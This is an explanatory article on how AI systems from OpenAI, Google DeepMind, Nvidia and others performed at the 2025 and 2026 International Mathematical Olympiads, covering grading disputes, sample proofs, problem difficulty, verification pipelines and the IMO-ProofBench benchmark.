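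The IMO does not appear to have published the text of its 2026 rules, so Buzzard's criticism still applies. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate contest for school students, issued a public rulebook for AI models that summer. The IOAI (2026) opened registration from 1 June to 15 July and gave each model a six-hour window on each of two competition days. Registered companies received the tasks at the start of the students' rounds and could not share them. The reports on the IMO mention a time limit for the AI systems but do not give its length.

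## OpenAI's graders, public readings of the proofs and later tests

OpenAI arranged its own grading. By Noam Brown's account, the IMO had offered the company only a Lean event, which it declined, so it had no IMO coordinators to grade its proofs. According to Alexander Wei's announcement, three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently, and a score became final only when all three agreed. They gave full marks to the proofs of problems 1 to 5. The model gave no solution to problem 6, and Wei said it "knew" that it didn't have a correct one.

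In *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a Sequoia Capital interview with three of the researchers, Wei said the push for the IMO had lasted only a couple of months. The IMO's email about the Lean event therefore arrived around when the work began, which may help explain the improvised marking.

Wei did not name the graders or describe their ties to OpenAI. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), written with Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis said he understood that OpenAI had hired them. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI disclosed how many people graded each proof and how they decided its score, but its graders worked without the official marking scheme.

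### Luong's objection

Thang Luong of DeepMind objected on 20 July, the day before DeepMind's own announcement. He wrote on X that the IMO has an official marking guideline that outsiders cannot get, and that without it "no medal claim can be made". He added, "With one point deducted, it is a Silver, not Gold."

The arithmetic is right, because 35 was the minimum for gold and 34 would have been a silver. Luong almost certainly meant "if one point were deducted", although Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) presents his remark as a claim that OpenAI had lost a point. Luong had just complained that nobody had marked the proofs under the official scheme, so nobody could have deducted a point under it, and OpenAI's own graders deducted none.

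Luong's objection matters only if one of the proofs has a flaw. A marking scheme determines how many points to deduct for gaps and award for partial solutions, but a complete and correct proof earns 7 points under any scheme. However, coordinators can be strict about what counts as complete, and Evan Chen called the 2025 scheme he worked with harsh. An outside grader might accept a thinly justified step that would have lost a student a point.

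Both companies published their proofs, so anyone with enough mathematical knowledge can check them for errors. Marcus and Davis judged all ten proofs correct; Davis had placed sixth in the US olympiad as a schoolboy. An online commenter who read both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 expected each answer to score 7 points. These readers did not have the marking scheme either, so they could not rule out a small deduction, but their judgments make it unlikely that OpenAI's graders accepted a proof with a serious error.

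### Two proofs of problem 1

Problem 1 shows how differently the two models could write up similar mathematics. For a whole number $n \ge 3$, the points $(a, b)$ with positive whole-number coordinates and $a + b \le n + 1$ form a triangle with $n$ points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, meaning the x-axis, the y-axis or the line $x + y = 0$. Contestants had to find every possible number of sunny lines in a set of $n$ different lines that together cover all the points. The possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3 for every $n$.

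Most people shrink the triangle one side at a time, as does the reference solution by Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*. The argument can run as follows:

1. The outline of the triangle contains $3n - 3$ points. A line that does not run along a side meets the outline at most twice, so $n$ such lines cover at most $2n$ of these points. When $n \ge 4$, that is too few, and at least one line must run along a side.
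2. Remove that line and the points on it. This leaves a triangle one size smaller and one line fewer. The removed line was not sunny, so the number of sunny lines stays the same. Repeat until $n = 3$.
3. For $n = 3$, it is easy to find covers with 0, 1 and 3 sunny lines. Suppose there were exactly two. If the remaining line runs along a side, it leaves three points, and no sunny line passes through two of them. If it does not, it misses all three points on the side parallel to it, and each sunny line covers at most one of those. Either way, two sunny lines are not enough.

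The commenter who read both proofs said OpenAI's model had taken this usual human approach. Gemini's proof, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025), removes all the lines that are not sunny in one go:

1. Suppose $v$ of the lines are vertical. The column $x = a$ contains $n + 1 - a$ points. If no line runs along it, the vertical lines miss it and each of the other $n - v$ lines covers at most one of its points. Then $n + 1 - a \le n - v$, so $a \ge v + 1$. The vertical lines must therefore be exactly $x = 1, 2, \ldots, v$. The same reasoning applies in the other two directions.
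2. If $k$ lines are sunny, the other $n - k$ lines strip $n - k$ layers from the outside. They leave a triangle with $k$ points along each side, which the $k$ sunny lines must cover by themselves. Conversely, adding diagonal lines to such a cover rebuilds the larger triangle, so $n$ no longer matters.
3. For $k = 0$ there is nothing to cover, and for $k = 1$ there is one point. For $k = 2$ there are three points, no two of them on a sunny line, so two lines fail. For $k \ge 3$ the outline has $3k - 3$ points and the lines cover at most $2k$ of them, which forces $k = 3$. The lines $y = x$, $2x + y = 5$ and $x + 2y = 5$ then do the job.

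The commenter found Gemini's approach less intuitive but much neater in the end, and wondered whether a very similar problem had appeared in Google's training data. Another commenter doubted that the approach was much neater overall, but liked the lemma in step 1.

The research group Epoch AI was less impressed by either proof. Its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes the two models' arguments for shrinking the triangle as logically similar, with both using paragraphs of algebra where Chen needs one sentence. It attributes this to language models lacking the spatial intuition to see that removing one side of the triangle leaves a smaller triangle. That may be true, but Gemini's algebra also proves more than Chen's sentence does. It determines the position of every line that is not sunny, after which the awkward case of two sunny lines takes almost no work.

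### Correctness and style

Readers disagreed far more about the writing than about the mathematics. A forum post, *GDM also claims IMO gold medal*, contrasted Gemini's neat proofs with OpenAI's "raw scratchpad". The OpenAI model's proofs were full of clipped fragments and reassuring remarks. In its solution to problem 3, one step has "So cannot. So indeed:" just before the result. Epoch AI found the logic perfectly human despite the odd phrasing.

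Marcus and Davis thought three of OpenAI's answers were correct but significantly worse than DeepMind's. Those to problems 1 and 4 were longer and less well organised. On problem 2, the geometry problem, OpenAI's model turned everything into algebra and wrote more than 300 lines of it. Gemini's proof mixes classical geometry with algebra, although Marcus and Davis credited it with the classical kind of proof that the problem's setters had in mind. It identifies a key point as the centre of one of the triangle's excircles, but later computes lengths with vectors and uses coordinates to check which side of a line two points lie on.

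They did not want OpenAI to lose points for style, since markers accept many untidy scripts from students. But markers can more easily miss a gap in a proof that is hard to follow, so the praise for Gemini's clarity has some bearing on how far to trust the marks.

Marcus and Davis also wrote that Gemini ran under the IMO's supervision. DeepMind did not claim this, and it noted that the IMO had not reviewed its processes, which makes supervision doubtful.

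### How hard the five problems were

How impressive five correct proofs are depends on how hard the problems were. Epoch AI used Chen's difficulty ratings, in which an easy IMO problem may get 5 and a "brutal" one gets 50. Chen rated Problems 1 through 6 of 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50, respectively. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. In May 2025 Google reported that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The 2025 IMO had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so a model slightly better than its predecessors and one much better could both have scored 35. Epoch AI concluded that the result revealed little about new abilities, but it did see progress in reliability, because each model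 could submit only one answer per problem and all five solutions were free of logical gaps.

MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, ran several publicly available models on the 2025 paper. For each answer, a model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and people graded the winner. Each model made four such attempts per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models released before the contest, with 31.6% of the points, or about 13 out of 42, which was not enough for bronze. It solved problem 3 in at least one attempt and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. No public model solved problem 1.

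Better instructions and more computing made up much of the difference. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got full solutions to problems 1 to 5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro without any further training. Their procedure works like this:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
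2. It reviews and improves its own work. This gives it a fresh allowance of reasoning, because a single attempt almost always used up the maximum of 32,768 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes).
3. The same model, now told to act as a strict grader, lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
4. The model corrects the solution, and the checking starts again.
5. The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times.

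In the first version, Huang and Yang told the model to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. They later removed both hints and still got solutions, using more computation. The procedure also worked with xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, though GPT-5 came out after the contest and its training data might have included solutions. All three models failed on problem 6.

Huang and Yang worked on these problems after the contest, so an exam held after they published their code is a fairer test. MathArena ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one such exam, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The model scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the code, a score that would have placed third among 434 contestants.

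### IMO-ProofBench

If a public model with careful prompting could solve the same five problems, the 35 points alone would not be enough to conclude that DeepMind's special model was any better. Their scores did differ on a harder set of problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems that require written proofs. The 30 problems in the advanced half form five complete IMO-style papers. IMO medallists wrote 18 new problems for it, six are altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, and six come unchanged from the 2025 USAMO. Human experts gave each solution between 0 and 7 points.

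| System | Basic half | Advanced half | New problems within the advanced half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO model | 89.0% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, public version | 83.8% | 37.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Huang and Yang procedure | 69.5% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 | 59.0% | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% | 15.9% |

The IMO model had a large lead over everything the public could use, including the product Google sold under nearly the same name. The prompting procedure that had produced five solutions to the 2025 paper raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the advanced half by only about seven percentage points. Epoch AI was therefore probably right that the 2025 problems revealed little, but DeepMind's model had abilities that they did not test.

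The results also suggest that the perfect marks on problems 1 to 5 were better than the IMO model's usual performance. Scores of 65.7% and 61.1% equal about 28 and 26 points on an average six-problem paper, both below the gold cut-offs of 2024 and 2025. By this measure, the model would usually earn a high silver and could win gold on a favourable paper.

DeepMind's researchers had an interest in the outcome. They built the benchmark and write that it played a crucial role in developing the IMO model. They had experts grade many internal versions on the advanced half, so even the new problems were not a fresh test for the team that chose among those versions. This could have inflated the IMO model's lead over the public version, but it seems unlikely to explain all 28 percentage points.

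Luong and colleagues also tested how well models grade proofs. They asked each model to sort 1,000 solutions that experts had already graded into correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect, without a reference solution. The IMO model chose the right category 50.2% of the time. If the model selected the answers submitted in July 2025 from several of its own attempts, which Joseph Myers thought acceptable, it did so when its grading was still quite unreliable.

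### Open and unofficial results in 2026

By the next Olympiad, outsiders could examine a gold-level system in detail. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's entry, to which the official graders gave 30 points in 2026, one more than gold required. The system worked in ordinary prose, as Gemini had a year earlier, and used no formal prover, outside tools or internet access. It solved four problems completely and earned one point each on problems 3 and 6.

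The team released its two specially trained models, the training data, the code and the submitted proofs. It also published the details that DeepMind had withheld about attempts, selection and computing:

- **Attempts.** Three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. If none passed, they revised the most promising ones, 192 revisions at a time, for up to eight rounds.
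- **Selection.** A proof passed when 16 separate model judgments all called it complete and correct. The models then graded the finalists 48 times each, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.
- **Computing.** The system found all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes of the start of the relevant session. The whole run generated about 2.3 billion tokens and took about 4,800 hours of GPU time.

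A student writes one proof of each problem, or at most a few. These figures give some idea of how much a system may do "within 4.5 hours", though DeepMind's 2025 system may have worked quite differently.

Human marking still mattered in this run. At the deadline, the system's own checks gave it a score of about 32, and a separate panel of models that Moshkov and colleagues used afterwards gave roughly the same score. The official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models had given too much credit to flawed proofs.

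Systems from two Chinese companies had achieved perfect scores, as had others in Deedy Das's unofficial runs. Das concluded that the frontier of AI had "officially moved well past IMO math", AFP reported.
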